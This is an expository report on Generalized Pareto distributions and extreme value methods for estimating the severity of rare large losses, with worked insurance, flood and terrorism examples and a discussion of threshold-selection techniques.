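# Generalized Pareto distributions for estimating the severity of catastrophic harms, and their limits

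## How rare large losses are described: frequency, severity and tails

The Generalized Pareto Distribution (GPD) is a family of probability distributions that statisticians use to model losses above a high threshold. Hydrologists fit it to floods and insurers fit it to large claims, usually to estimate the probability of an event larger than any on record. It belongs to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest observations in a sample. The method is hard to apply to catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence (AI) because there are few records of severity and the technology changes fast.

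Much of the vocabulary comes from insurance because larger claims dominate the total that an insurer pays out (Albrecher and Beirlant, *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, 2025). An insurer can therefore know its ordinary claims very well and still misjudge what it will owe.

### Frequency and severity

Actuaries distinguish how often losses occur from how bad each one is. Frequency is the number of events per unit of time. Severity is the size of the harm from one event, in money, deaths or another stated unit. The two can move in opposite directions. For example, better wiring may make fires rarer in a city while taller buildings make each fire more expensive.

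Suppose that a company suffers five serious fires a year on average, each costing at least 1 million euros, and that the probability of a given fire costing more than x million is 1/x². One fire in 100 then costs more than 10 million. Five fires a year, of which one in 100 is that large, make 0.05 such fires a year, or one every 20 years on average. If fires also strike independently of one another and at a constant average rate (the Poisson assumption), the probability of at least one fire above x in a year is

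1 − exp(−λ · P(X > x)),

where λ is the yearly number of fires and X is the cost of one fire. For 10 million euros this gives 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%. With rare losses the yearly probability and the expected yearly number nearly coincide. With common ones they come apart: the company expects 1.25 fires a year above 2 million, and the probability of at least one is 71%.

Halving the number of fires halves the rate of fires costing more than 10 million, while halving the cost of every fire cuts that rate to a quarter, because only fires that would have cost more than 20 million still exceed 10 million. The size of the second reduction depends entirely on the shape of the severity distribution.

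Frequency and severity both depend on what counts as one event. A storm that damages ten thousand houses can be recorded as ten thousand modest claims or a single enormous one. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, often write catastrophe contracts that treat the sum of all claims from the same event as one claim, as Albrecher and Beirlant describe. Anyone who compares two sets of loss records has to check first how each defines an event.

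Frequency must also be estimated separately, because a model of how large a claim is once it has passed 250,000 dollars contains no information about how many claims will pass that threshold. The Society of Actuaries' *Modeling Extreme Events* makes this point about health insurance and warns that logistic regression, the usual tool for predicting whether a patient's claims will pass the threshold, tends to underestimate the probability when such cases are rare.

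### Quantiles, return levels and expected shortfall

The *distribution* of a loss assigns probabilities to all its possible sizes. In the distribution for the company's fires, the probability that a fire costs more than x million euros is 1/x², for any x of at least 1.

The *exceedance probability* of a level is the probability that a loss is larger than that level. For 10 million euros it is 1%.

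A *quantile* is the loss level that corresponds to a chosen probability. The 0.99 quantile is the cost that 99% of fires stay at or below, which here is 10 million.

A *return level* combines frequency with severity. It is the loss exceeded on average once in a stated number of years. The company's 20-year return level is 10 million euros and its 100-year return level is 22.4 million, the loss at which 5/x² equals one hundredth. The phrase "100-year loss" misleads people into expecting such losses at regular intervals. Under the Poisson assumption, the probability of at least one such loss is about 10% in any decade and 63% in any century, which leaves a 37% chance of a century without one.

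Banks and insurers call a high quantile of their losses the *value at risk*. The 99% value at risk of a single fire is 10 million euros. Regulators usually define it over a whole year, and *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing* (2013) points out that the one-year value at risk at level 1 − 1/*t* equals the *t*-year return level. The European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers use a one-year 99.5% value at risk, which is a 1-in-200-year loss.

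Value at risk shows where the worst cases begin but not how bad they get. *Expected shortfall*, also called conditional value at risk, is the average loss in a stated fraction of the worst cases. The worst 1% of the company's fires cost 20 million euros on average, twice the loss at which that 1% begins. The Swiss Solvency Test uses expected shortfall at 99% over one year.

### Light and heavy tails

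The tail of a distribution covers the largest losses. The fire losses in the example follow a Pareto distribution, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who used it to describe incomes. The exceedance probability of a loss x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α is the *tail index*, here equal to 2. A smaller tail index means a heavier tail. In this report, *heavy tail* always means a power-law tail.

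The exponential distribution is the standard light-tailed comparison. Its exceedance probability is e^(−x/m), where m is the mean. The company's fires cause an average loss of 2 million euros, so the exponential distribution with the same mean has m = 2.

| Loss as a multiple of the mean | Exponential: probability of a larger loss | Pareto (α = 2): probability of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2 million) | 37% | 25% |
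| 3 (6 million) | 5.0% | 2.8% |
| 10 (20 million) | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 400 |
| 100 (200 million) | 1 in 2.7 × 10^43 | 1 in 40,000 |

The light-tailed exponential distribution produces more large losses than the heavy-tailed Pareto for thresholds up to about four times the mean. A loss above ten times the mean is 55 times as likely under the Pareto. A loss above a hundred times the mean is practically impossible under the exponential but only very rare under the Pareto.

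A risk measure taken too close to the body of the distribution can miss the difference between an exponential and a Pareto tail. *New Bayesian method for estimation of Value at Risk and Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) gives closed formulas for the exponential case. For an exponential with a mean of 2 million euros, the 99% value at risk is 9.2 million, close to the 10 million for the Pareto. The expected shortfalls differ much more, at 11.2 million for the exponential and 20 million for the Pareto.

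That gap widens further out. Past any level, an exponential loss overshoots by one mean on average, however high the level. For a Pareto loss the average beyond a level is α/(α − 1) times the level, a formula that Charpentier and Flachaire (2019) set out in *Pareto models for risk management*. With α = 2 the fires above 10 million average 20 million and the fires above 100 million average 200 million. (The multiplier grows without limit as α falls towards 1, where the mean becomes infinite.)

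Heavy tails also change how disasters happen. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, points out that if two people drawn at random have heights that add up to 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. If they instead have a combined wealth of 36 million dollars, one of them most likely owns nearly all of it. The company's fires behave like wealth, in that one fire above 40 million euros is a hundred times as probable as a given pair of fires both above 20 million. Under an exponential distribution, the two probabilities are equal. An insurer with light-tailed claims mostly has to fear a run of bad ones, and it can protect itself by pooling many customers, but a single heavy-tailed claim can be enough to cause a disaster.

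A safety margin does not correct for the wrong type of tail either. Charpentier and Flachaire recount that banks used to compute value at risk from the normal distribution, whose tail is even lighter than the exponential's, and then multiply by three. In the fire example, the exponential puts the 1-in-40,000 loss at 21 million euros. Tripling that gives 64 million, but the Pareto figure is 200 million.

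### What a loss record leaves out

The simplest estimate of an exceedance probability is the share of recorded losses above the level in question. This estimate uses the *empirical distribution*, and it works well where there are many recorded losses. Above the largest recorded loss, however, the estimate is always zero, whatever the true probability.

If losses are independent and all follow one continuous distribution, the next loss after *n* recorded ones has a probability of 1/(*n* + 1) of being the new largest. This probability is the same for light and heavy tails, so it cannot be used to estimate how far a new record will exceed the old one. Taleb calls the part of the distribution beyond the largest recorded loss the hidden tail. He calculates that the empirical distribution for US stock-market indices understates losses deep in the tail by a factor of between 5 and 70, though any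 such figure depends on the model chosen for the hidden tail. He gives the example of the 1910 flood mark in Paris, which people easily mistake for the highest water possible when it shows only the highest so far.

The absence of large losses is also weak evidence about whether losses follow the exponential distribution or the Pareto. In a record of 100 fires, the probability of finding none above 20 million euros is 99.5% under the exponential and 78% under the Pareto.

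One remedy is to fit a smooth curve to all the recorded losses and use it to estimate the probabilities of losses larger than the maximum. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, tried this on 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than 1 million kroner from 1980 to 1990, the largest of which was 263 million. He fitted the whole record with two curves then common in insurance, the lognormal (in which the logarithm of the loss follows a normal distribution) and the ordinary Pareto. He then fitted GPDs only to the losses above a threshold, using five thresholds between 3 and 20 million.

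| Estimated loss, in millions of kroner | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, all losses | 36 | 82 | 239 |
| Ordinary Pareto, all losses | 66 | 235 | 1,453 |
| GPD, only losses above a threshold | 38–46 | 95–147 | 306–770 |

These are fractions of losses rather than of years, so at 196 losses a year, a 1-in-10,000 loss comes about twice a century. The two whole-record curves differ by a factor of less than two for the 1-in-200 loss, a size that Danish insurers had seen about eleven times, and by a factor of six for the 1-in-10,000 loss. McNeil judged the lognormal tail slightly too thin for the highest losses and the Pareto so cautious that it could lead to unrealistically high prices.

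A curve fitted to all the losses can describe the largest ones poorly, because small losses mostly determine its slope and that slope may no longer hold at larger sizes. Only 36 of the 2,156 losses exceeded 20 million kroner. The standard fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the whole set of observations most probable, and every loss contributes a term to that calculation. For the ordinary Pareto, the estimate of 1/α is the average logarithm of the losses, after dividing each loss by the smallest possible loss. The 263-million fire contributes 5.6 to the sum and a 2-million fire contributes 0.7, so the largest fire in eleven years counts as much as eight 2-million fires and supplies about a third of one percent of the total.

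A fit to the whole record can still give a plausible estimate of extreme losses. McNeil also fitted a GPD to all 2,156 losses and estimated the 1-in-10,000 loss at 410 million, within the range of his threshold fits. That range is wide, and the estimates change with the choice of threshold. The advantage of threshold fits is that small losses no longer determine the estimate.

### From floods to insurance to catastrophe

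Hydrologists took up extreme value methods long before insurers did, and traditionally applied them to annual maxima, the highest level of a river in each year. Annual maxima are convenient but discard useful data, because a year with three great floods contributes only one number, the same as a year with none. Early work on fire insurance had the same limitation because it used only the largest claim in each period. *Extreme Value Theory and Large Fire Losses* extended the techniques to all the large losses available. Threshold methods follow the same principle by keeping every loss above a chosen level.

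Threshold models suited insurance. Actuaries had modelled large losses with Pareto distributions since the 1920s, and a common form of reinsurance already used a threshold. Under an excess-of-loss contract, the insurer pays each claim up to a fixed amount and the reinsurer pays the rest, often up to a limit. To price the contract, the reinsurer needs to know how many claims will exceed the fixed amount and by how much, and a threshold model estimates both.

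The same calculation can be applied to harms that ordinary insurance doesn't cover. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated how likely an attack as deadly as those of 11 September 2001 had been, given the rest of the historical record. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest event. Clauset and Woodard removed them from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, then fitted several tail models, including power laws, to the more lethal attacks that remained, roughly those with ten or more deaths. They repeated the fit on many random resamplings of the data to allow for chance in the record. They put the probability of at least one attack of that size during the period at 11–35%, which is too high to call the event an outlier.

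The estimate extrapolates from attacks that killed dozens to one that killed thousands, which assumes that the same process produced both. Clauset and Woodard acknowledge that treating the world's terrorism as a single process is unusual, because local circumstances drive most attacks. In support, they can point to the power-law pattern, which persists over four decades and across types of weapon. In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to comments on the paper, they call that regularity a puzzle and leave its cause to further research.

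## The Generalized Pareto Distribution and the theorem that justifies it

A theorem gives analysts a reason to choose the GPD over other curves for losses above a high threshold. Under a condition that nearly all textbook distributions meet, the distribution of excesses over a threshold approaches a GPD as the threshold rises, whatever the smaller losses look like. An analyst then needs only two numbers for the severity of large losses, a scale and a shape, and one more for their frequency.

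### The formula and its three cases

Let u be the threshold and let Y be the excess of a loss over u. A loss of $13 million over a threshold of $10 million has an excess of $3 million. Under a GPD, the probability of an excess larger than y is

P(Y > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ) when ξ is not zero,

P(Y > y) = e^(−y/σ) when ξ is zero.

The scale parameter σ is a positive number in the same unit as the losses, and the shape parameter ξ has no unit. As ξ shrinks towards zero the power formula turns smoothly into the exponential one. (Some authors use k = −ξ instead, so it pays to check the sign before comparing published values.)

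When ξ is negative, the losses have an upper limit, because no excess can be larger than −σ/ξ. When ξ = −1, the GPD is the uniform distribution, so all excesses between 0 and σ are equally likely.

When ξ is zero, the GPD is the exponential distribution with mean σ.

When ξ is positive, the GPD is a Pareto distribution shifted to start at zero, with tail index α = 1/ξ. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005) note in their lecture slides that the average of Y^k does not exist when k is at least 1/ξ. A GPD with ξ = 0.5 therefore has no finite variance, and one with ξ = 1 has no finite mean. If ξ is below 1, the mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ).

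Suppose an industry records 50 losses above $10 million in ten years, and a GPD with σ = 8 and ξ = 0.5 describes their excesses in millions of dollars. The table compares this GPD with two others with the same scale but different shapes.

| Probability that a loss above $10 million also exceeds | ξ = −0.5 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 million | 88% | 88% | 89% |
| $20 million | 14% | 29% | 38% |
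| $50 million | 0 | 0.67% | 8.2% |
| $100 million | 0 | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 44 |
| $1 billion | 0 | 1 in 5.5 × 10^53 | 1 in 3,953 |

The three distributions are almost impossible to tell apart just above the threshold. With ξ = −0.5 no loss can exceed $26 million, while with ξ = 0.5 one loss in 44 exceeds $100 million. The far tail depends almost entirely on ξ, but the losses just above the threshold, which are the most numerous, provide little information about ξ.

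### The theorem and its condition

For any loss X, whatever its distribution, the probability that the excess over u is larger than y is a ratio of two tail probabilities:

P(X − u > y | X > u) = P(X > u + y) / P(X > u).

The vertical bar means "given that". Mathematicians came to this ratio partly by studying lifetimes. *Residual Life Time at Great Age* (Balkema and de Haan, 1974) examined how much longer something lasts once it has reached a great age, which is the excess of its lifetime over a threshold. *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* (Pickands, 1975) used the same limit to estimate the probabilities of extremely large future observations. The result is now called the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem.

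In words, if the condition below holds, the distribution of the excesses over u approaches a GPD as u rises towards the upper end of the distribution. In symbols, there is a number ξ, and for each threshold a positive scale σ(u), such that

P(X − u > y | X > u) − (1 + ξy/σ(u))^(−1/ξ) → 0 as u → x_max,

where x_max is the largest possible loss, or infinity if there is none. When ξ is zero, e^(−y/σ(u)) replaces the power. The convergence is uniform, which means that the largest error over all values of y also shrinks to zero. The shape ξ is a single number, but the scale changes with the threshold.

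The condition concerns the largest, M, of n independent losses drawn from the distribution. As n grows, M moves towards the upper end of the distribution. The loss distribution lies in a *domain of attraction* if there are numbers a_n > 0 and b_n for which the distribution of (M − b_n)/a_n converges to a limit that is not concentrated on a single point. Smith and Weissman, in *Extreme Values*, credit Pickands with proving that the excesses approach a GPD if and only if this condition holds, and that the excesses and the maxima share the same ξ.

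Pickands wrote that the condition "holds for all common continuous distribution functions". Uniform and beta distributions, which have upper limits, give a negative ξ. The normal, lognormal, exponential and gamma distributions all give ξ = 0, although the lognormal produces far larger extremes than the normal. Pareto and Student's t distributions give a positive ξ. For Student's t, ξ is one divided by the degrees of freedom.

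The theorem describes a single loss from a fixed distribution, so it holds even if real losses cluster in time. The independent losses in its condition are only a thought experiment. Independence matters later, when an analyst counts losses per year or estimates the parameters from a record. The theorem does require the distribution to be fixed, because if the process that produces losses changes, each version of the process has its own tail.

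### Why a Pareto tail gives a GPD

The proof takes three lines for a pure Pareto distribution. Let P(X > x) = (c/x)^α for every x above some smallest loss c. For any threshold u of at least c,

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (c/(u + y))^α / (c/u)^α = (1 + y/u)^(−α).

If we set ξ = 1/α and σ = u/α, then ξy/σ equals y/u, and the right-hand side becomes (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), which is the GPD formula. The match is exact at every threshold, and the formula does not contain c. The company fires in the previous section had α = 2, so the excesses of fires above 10 million euros follow a GPD with ξ = 0.5 and σ = 5 million euros.

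Real losses rarely follow a Pareto distribution over their whole range. Charpentier and Flachaire observe that in practice distributions are strictly Pareto only above a threshold that may be very large. The theorem needs less than that. Smith and Weissman show that the same substitution works whenever

P(X > tx) / P(X > t) → x^(−α) as t → ∞, for every positive x.

For x = 2, this means that at very large losses, doubling the loss divides the probability of exceeding it by a nearly constant factor, which is four when α = 2. The distribution can take any form at smaller losses, provided that the ratio converges as losses grow.

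### Raising the threshold

A GPD has the useful property of *threshold stability*. Suppose that the excesses over u follow a GPD with parameters σ and ξ, and that someone raises the threshold from u to v. Among the losses above v, the probability of an excess over v larger than z is

[1 + ξ(v − u + z)/σ]^(−1/ξ) / [1 + ξ(v − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

Multiplying the inside of both brackets by σ and dividing one by the other gives

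[1 + ξz/(σ + ξ(v − u))]^(−1/ξ).

This is again a GPD. The shape is still ξ, and the new scale is σ + ξ(v − u).

If ξ is below 1, the mean excess over v is therefore (σ + ξ(v − u))/(1 − ξ), which is a straight line when plotted against v. Analysts look for this line in some of the graphical checks they use to choose a threshold. In the industry example, the mean excess is $16 million over a threshold of $10 million and $56 million over a threshold of $50 million.

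Threshold stability also explains why the limit has to be a GPD. If the excess distribution settles into a fixed form as the threshold rises, raising the threshold further can change only its scale. GPDs are the only distributions with this property at every threshold.

Extrapolation relies on the same property. An analyst who estimates ξ from losses of tens of millions and applies it to losses of a billion assumes that the excesses already follow a GPD closely at the lower threshold. Given that assumption, the same estimate of ξ can be used at any higher threshold.

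### Adding the frequency of large losses

To obtain yearly probabilities, the peaks-over-threshold method adds to the GPD a Poisson model for the number of exceedances, with an average of λ a year, and assumes that their excesses are independent draws from the same GPD. The yearly rate of losses above any level x higher than u is then

λ(x) = λ · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ),

and the probability of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − e^(−λ(x)). For a single loss of any size, replacing λ with the probability that a loss exceeds u turns the same expression into the probability that it exceeds x.

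Smith and Weissman show that under this model the largest loss of the year follows a generalized extreme value distribution, the family derived from the theory of maxima. A hydrologist who fits annual maxima and one who fits exceedances are therefore estimating the same tail with the same ξ. Smith and Weissman also distinguish a trend in the rate of exceedances from a trend in their size. In a changing climate, heatwaves could become more frequent while the distribution of excess temperatures stays the same.

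The *T*-year return level is the loss x at which λ(x) equals 1/*T*. Solving for x gives

x = u + (σ/ξ) · [(λT)^ξ − 1],

which applies when λ*T* is at least 1, since otherwise the answer would fall below the threshold. When ξ is zero the formula becomes u + σ · ln(λT).

Expected shortfall follows from threshold stability. If q is the level at which the worst cases begin, the excesses over q follow a GPD with scale σ + ξ(q − u), so the average loss beyond q is

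q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ).

Dodson's *Extreme Value Theory* gives an equivalent formula in terms of the probability of the worst cases. Both formulas require ξ to be below 1.

### The yearly probability of a billion-dollar loss

In the industry example, 50 losses in ten years make λ = 5 a year. A loss of $1 billion has an excess of 990 over the threshold of 10, in millions of dollars. The probability that an exceedance is at least that large is

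(1 + 0.5 × 990/8)^(−2) = 62.875^(−2) = 0.000253,

or 1 in 3,953. Five exceedances a year bring the rate to 0.00126 a year, and the probability of at least one in a year is the same to three figures. The industry should expect a loss above $1 billion about once in 790 years.

We can check the formulas by repeating the calculation from a threshold of $50 million. The new scale is 8 + 0.5 × 40 = 28. The probability that a loss above $10 million also exceeds $50 million is 3.5^(−2), or 8.2%, so about four of the 50 losses should be that large, and the yearly rate is 0.408. The probability that a loss above $50 million also exceeds $1 billion is (1 + 0.5 × 950/28)^(−2), or 0.0031. Multiplying this by 0.408 gives 0.00126 again.

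The agreement confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence for the model, because any GPD would pass the same check. Discarding the losses below $50 million and fitting a new GPD to the remaining four would almost certainly give a different answer.

The same parameters produce the other risk measures.

| Measure | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10-year return level | $107 million |
| 100-year return level | $352 million |
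| 1,000-year return level | $1.13 billion |
| Start of the worst 1% of losses above $10 million | $154 million |
| Average of that worst 1% | $314 million |
| Average of losses above $1 billion | $2.01 billion |

Each tenfold increase in the return period multiplies the return level by a little over three, a factor that approaches the square root of ten as the period grows. With ξ = 0 and the same scale, each tenfold increase would add only about $18 million.

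These figures are calculated as if σ and ξ were known exactly, but estimates from 50 losses are uncertain. The record would also probably contain nothing close to $1 billion. Under this model, there is a 74% chance that no loss in ten years exceeds $200 million. The estimate of 790 years therefore relies on the assumption that the tail has the same shape up to $1 billion as it does over the observed losses, which are mostly below $200 million.

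### How slowly the approximation can improve

The theorem describes the limit as the threshold rises, but every analysis uses a finite threshold. The theorem does not specify how high that threshold must be, or bound the error at a given threshold. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, note that most distributions change gradually from body to tail, so there is no "correct threshold".

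The speed of convergence depends on the distribution. For pure Pareto and exponential distributions the error is zero at every threshold. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) describes the full range as "infinitely fast to logarithmically slow (or worse)". *Strong Convergence of Peaks Over a Threshold* (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2023) studies this speed for excesses under several measures of distance between distributions. Such rates are hard to use on real losses because they depend on finer features of the tail that Belzile and Davison consider extremely difficult to estimate.

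The normal distribution is the classic slow case. Take a threshold of t standard deviations above the mean. To a first approximation, the probability that a normal variable above t also exceeds t + y/t is

exp(−y − y²/(2t²)).

As t grows, the second term vanishes and leaves e^(−y), the exponential distribution, so the limiting ξ is zero. But the second term still matters at any threshold that data can reach. With t = 3 and y = 5, the exponential gives a probability of 1 in 148, while the true figure is about 1 in 880.

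A GPD fitted to normal data compensates for this with a negative ξ. Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to ten million simulated exceedances above each of several thresholds, which leaves almost no sampling error. The fitted ξ was −0.123 above the 90% quantile, −0.117 above the 95% quantile and −0.088 above the 99% quantile. All three fits imply an upper limit, although a normal variable has none.

Higher thresholds help very little. The *penultimate approximation* uses the ξ that matches the curvature of the tail at a given threshold. For the normal distribution, this ξ is −0.127 at the 99% quantile. It is still −0.01 at ten standard deviations, a level that a normal variable exceeds about once in 10^23 draws.

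Convergence is just as slow in the theory of maxima. For the largest of n normal observations, the error from using the limiting ξ shrinks like 1/log n, according to *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019). Halving this error requires squaring the number of observations, for example from a thousand to a million. Allowing ξ to be slightly negative improves the rate to 1/(log n)².

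Smith and Weissman advise statisticians to estimate ξ freely, even where theory gives a limit of zero. They also warn against taking a fitted upper limit as proof of a real one. It would also be a mistake to conclude from a fitted model with no maximum that no real limit exists. They construct a distribution that has a finite upper limit even though its limiting ξ is zero, and compare it to rainfall, where fitted models often have no maximum but meteorologists argue that the atmosphere can hold only so much moisture. The sign of ξ is therefore not enough to determine whether a harm has an upper limit.

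For the lognormal distribution, the error is in the other direction. Its limiting ξ is also zero, but GPDs fitted to it have a clearly positive ξ. Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to a million exceedances from a standard lognormal and compared the resulting estimates of the 1-in-1,000 loss with the true value.

| Threshold (quantile of all losses) | Fitted ξ | Estimated 1-in-1,000 loss, fitted ξ | Estimated 1-in-1,000 loss, ξ = 0 |
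|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.28 | 102.8% of true value | 50.5% of true value |
| 90% | 0.26 | 101.0% | 59.4% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 100.1% | 68.3% |
| 99% | 0.22 | 99.7% | 86.8% |

The fitted values of ξ are far from the limit but give excellent estimates, while the theoretically correct limit gives poor ones. This supports using the GPD as a flexible curve over a moderate range. Belzile and Davison therefore treat the main practical issue as whether the GPD extrapolates well to the levels an application needs, rather than whether ξ has reached its limit.

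The 1-in-1,000 loss is only moderately far into the tail, however. One in ten losses above the 99% threshold exceeds it, whereas the billion-dollar loss in the industry example was one exceedance in 3,953. A GPD that matches the lognormal's level, slope and curvature at the 99% threshold has ξ = 0.25. It overstates the probability of a loss as rare as one exceedance in 3,953 by a factor of about 2.5, and of one exceedance in a million by a factor of about 27. The best-fitting GPD, with ξ = 0.22, also overstates these probabilities, though by less, and none of the error in either case comes from a shortage of data.

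A fit can also understate how heavy the tail is. Belzile and Davison fit the absolute values of a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, for which the limiting ξ is 0.17. The fitted ξ is 0.06 above the 80% quantile and 0.14 above the 99% quantile, so the tail keeps getting heavier beyond the range of the fit. The ξ that an analyst estimates therefore depends on the threshold, as *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) also points out. Someone who sees only a fitted ξ of 0.2 cannot tell whether the true tail becomes lighter further out, as a lognormal's does, or heavier.

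### Distributions outside the theorem

Some distributions never approach a GPD at any threshold. Smith and Weissman give the example P(X > x) = 1/ln x, for x above e (about 2.72). Its tail is heavier than any power law's, so a GPD would need an infinite ξ to match it. For every threshold u, half of the losses above u also exceed u². If the unit is one dollar, half of all losses above a million dollars exceed a trillion. The logarithm of such a loss follows a Pareto distribution with α = 1, so the theorem does apply to the logarithms of the losses.

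Discrete distributions can fail for a different reason. Smith and Weissman describe the Poisson distribution and the geometric distribution, which counts failed attempts before the first success, as too lumpy for a smooth limit. Under a geometric distribution, the typical excess stays at the same number of units however high the threshold. A step of one unit never becomes small in comparison, so no smooth curve can match the distribution's steps.

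Death tolls are also whole numbers, but the theorem can still apply to them. If their tail decays like a power law, the typical excess grows in proportion to the threshold, so the one-death gap between possible values matters less as the threshold rises. The gap is negligible once the typical excess is three thousand deaths rather than three.

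## Choosing the threshold

Every GPD fit needs a finite threshold. If the threshold is too low, ordinary losses enter the fit and bias it. If it is too high, too few losses remain to estimate the scale and shape.

A log-gamma distribution with a limiting ξ of 1 illustrates both problems. When Belzile and Davison fitted GPDs to it as they had to the lognormal, the estimated 1-in-1,000 loss was 11% too high with the threshold at the 80% quantile, 2% too high at the 95% quantile and 0.5% too low at the 99% quantile. Real records are much shorter. In a record of 2,000 losses, 400, 100 and 20 would exceed those three thresholds. The standard error of the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances, so it would be about 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45 respectively. Moving from the lowest threshold to the highest removes nearly all the bias in the estimated loss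 but more than quadruples the standard error of ξ.

### Why a fixed percentage is not a sound rule

Many analysts avoid choosing a threshold for each dataset by always keeping the top 5% or 10% of losses. Under that rule, a larger sample reduces the sampling error but not the bias, because the threshold stays at the same quantile.

A short calculation shows how the percentage ought to change. Suppose that the bias in ξ grows in proportion to the fraction of losses kept. With k of n losses above the threshold, the expected squared error is

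a/k + b(k/n)²,

where a and b are constants. The first term is the sampling error and the second is the squared bias. The sum is smallest when k³ = an²/(2b), so the best k grows as n^(2/3). If the top 10% is right for 1,000 losses, the top 5% is right for 8,000 and the top 1% for a million. Other tails have other exponents, which analysts can hardly ever estimate. The calculation therefore rules out a constant percentage without supplying a better one.

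A percentage threshold also depends on where record-keeping starts. If an insurer stops recording claims below $1 million, the top 10% of its records becomes a smaller and more extreme group, even though its large claims have not changed. In a small sample, a percentage threshold can also leave very few losses to fit. Belzile and Davison suggest at least about 20 exceedances whatever the sample size, but the top 5% of 154 losses is fewer than eight.

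### The mean excess plot

The oldest of the common graphical checks is the mean excess plot. For each candidate threshold v, the analyst averages the amounts by which losses above v exceed it, then plots that average against v. If ξ is below 1, the points above a valid threshold should lie near the straight line derived in the previous section, which has slope ξ/(1 − ξ). A flat line means ξ = 0, a slope of 1 means ξ = 0.5, and a falling line means ξ is negative. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the plot is roughly straight.

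*A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots* (Ghosh and Resnick, 2009) proves that the plot converges to this line for large samples when ξ is between 0 and 1. In small samples, however, a single loss can produce most of the slope. Suppose that in the industry example from the previous section, which had 50 losses above $10 million and four above $50 million, one of those four was $1 billion. That loss adds $20 million to the mean excess over $10 million, which averages 50 losses, and $238 million to the mean excess over $50 million, which averages only four. It therefore adds more than 5 to the slope between the two thresholds, and a slope of that size corresponds to a ξ of about 0.84.

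Automated checks for straightness are not reliable either. Belzile and Davison tried an automated version of the plot on daily summer rainfall in Padova, Italy. The plot seemed to settle towards 50 mm, but the algorithm selected the lowest candidate threshold, 13.58 mm, and its fitted line ran below every point above 40 mm.

The mean excess plot fails when ξ is 1 or more, because the true mean excess is then infinite at every threshold. The average of any finite set of recorded excesses is still finite, so the plot looks normal. Ghosh and Resnick showed that it converges to a random curve, so two samples from the same distribution can give curves of different heights, however large the samples are. This happens because a few enormous losses make up most of the total excess. Raising the threshold barely changes the total but leaves fewer losses to divide it by, which is enough to make the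 plot rise. An analyst can't detect the problem from the slope s, because the formula for converting it to a shape, ξ = s/(1 + s), gives a value below 1 for every positive slope.

Confidence bounds on the mean excess plot help only with lighter tails. *Detecting tail behavior* (2015) derives such bounds from limit theorems, but a normal limit, their usual basis, requires finite variance and so a ξ below 0.5. In *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, Klar (2023) points out that the Danish fire losses probably fail this condition, even though their mean excess plot looks straight.

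Klar proposes a different plot. For each threshold u, it shows the average ratio of the difference between two losses to their sum, taken over all pairs of losses above u. Each ratio lies between 0 and 1, so the average exists for any distribution. For a pure Pareto distribution the average is the same at every threshold, about 0.39 when α = 1 and 0.23 when α = 2. Klar applied the plot to 40 losses from wind disasters, for which estimates of α under the Pareto model run from 0.61 to 0.79 and so imply an infinite mean. The average ratio was 0.45 for all 40 losses (α = 0.79), 0.33 for the 15 largest (α = 1.26) and 0.16 for the ten largest (α = 2.89), and Klar concluded that the Pareto model doesn't hold. But ten losses are very few, and a GPD with a larger scale than the pure Pareto's would also make the ratio fall before levelling off, so the plot is better evidence against the infinite mean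 than against a GPD.

### Parameter stability plots

A parameter stability plot works even when the mean is infinite, because it does not use averages of losses. The analyst fits a GPD above each candidate threshold and plots the estimates of ξ with their confidence intervals. Raising the threshold does not change the ξ of a GPD, so the estimates should agree at every threshold above a valid one. Analysts usually choose the lowest threshold whose estimate is consistent with those at all higher thresholds.

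The plot is hard to read because neighbouring estimates use nearly the same losses, so they move together and can look stable by coincidence. The confidence intervals also widen as the threshold rises, until they include almost any value of ξ. Both effects favour choosing a low threshold.

*Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (Murphy, Tawn and Varty, 2024) plots estimates of ξ against the threshold for two datasets. The first is 1,000 simulated values that followed a GPD with ξ = 0.1 above 1.0. Judging by the confidence intervals, any threshold above 0.3 would have been acceptable. The second is a notorious real case, 154 flood peaks on the River Nidd in Yorkshire between 1934 and 1969, for which the plot does not show which threshold to use. Low thresholds gave a ξ of about 0.5, which is a very heavy tail, and high thresholds gave about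 −0.5, which implies an upper limit on floods.

### Goodness-of-fit tests

Estimates of ξ can be stable even when the GPD fits the data badly, so it helps to test the fit directly. The analyst fits a GPD to the excesses over each candidate threshold and measures how far they are from the fitted distribution, for example with the Anderson–Darling statistic. Simulation then gives the p-value, which is the probability of a distance at least that large if the GPD were correct. A common rule is to choose the lowest threshold at which the p-value is not suspiciously small.

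The weakness of the rule is that each increase in the threshold discards data, so the test will eventually accept almost any distribution because too few observations remain to detect a poor fit. For example, formal tests did not reject the Pareto model for the wind losses, although Klar's plot cast doubt on it. Choosing the threshold with the highest p-value is no better. If the excesses follow a GPD above every candidate threshold, the p-values are random numbers between 0 and 1, so choosing the highest amounts to choosing a threshold at random.

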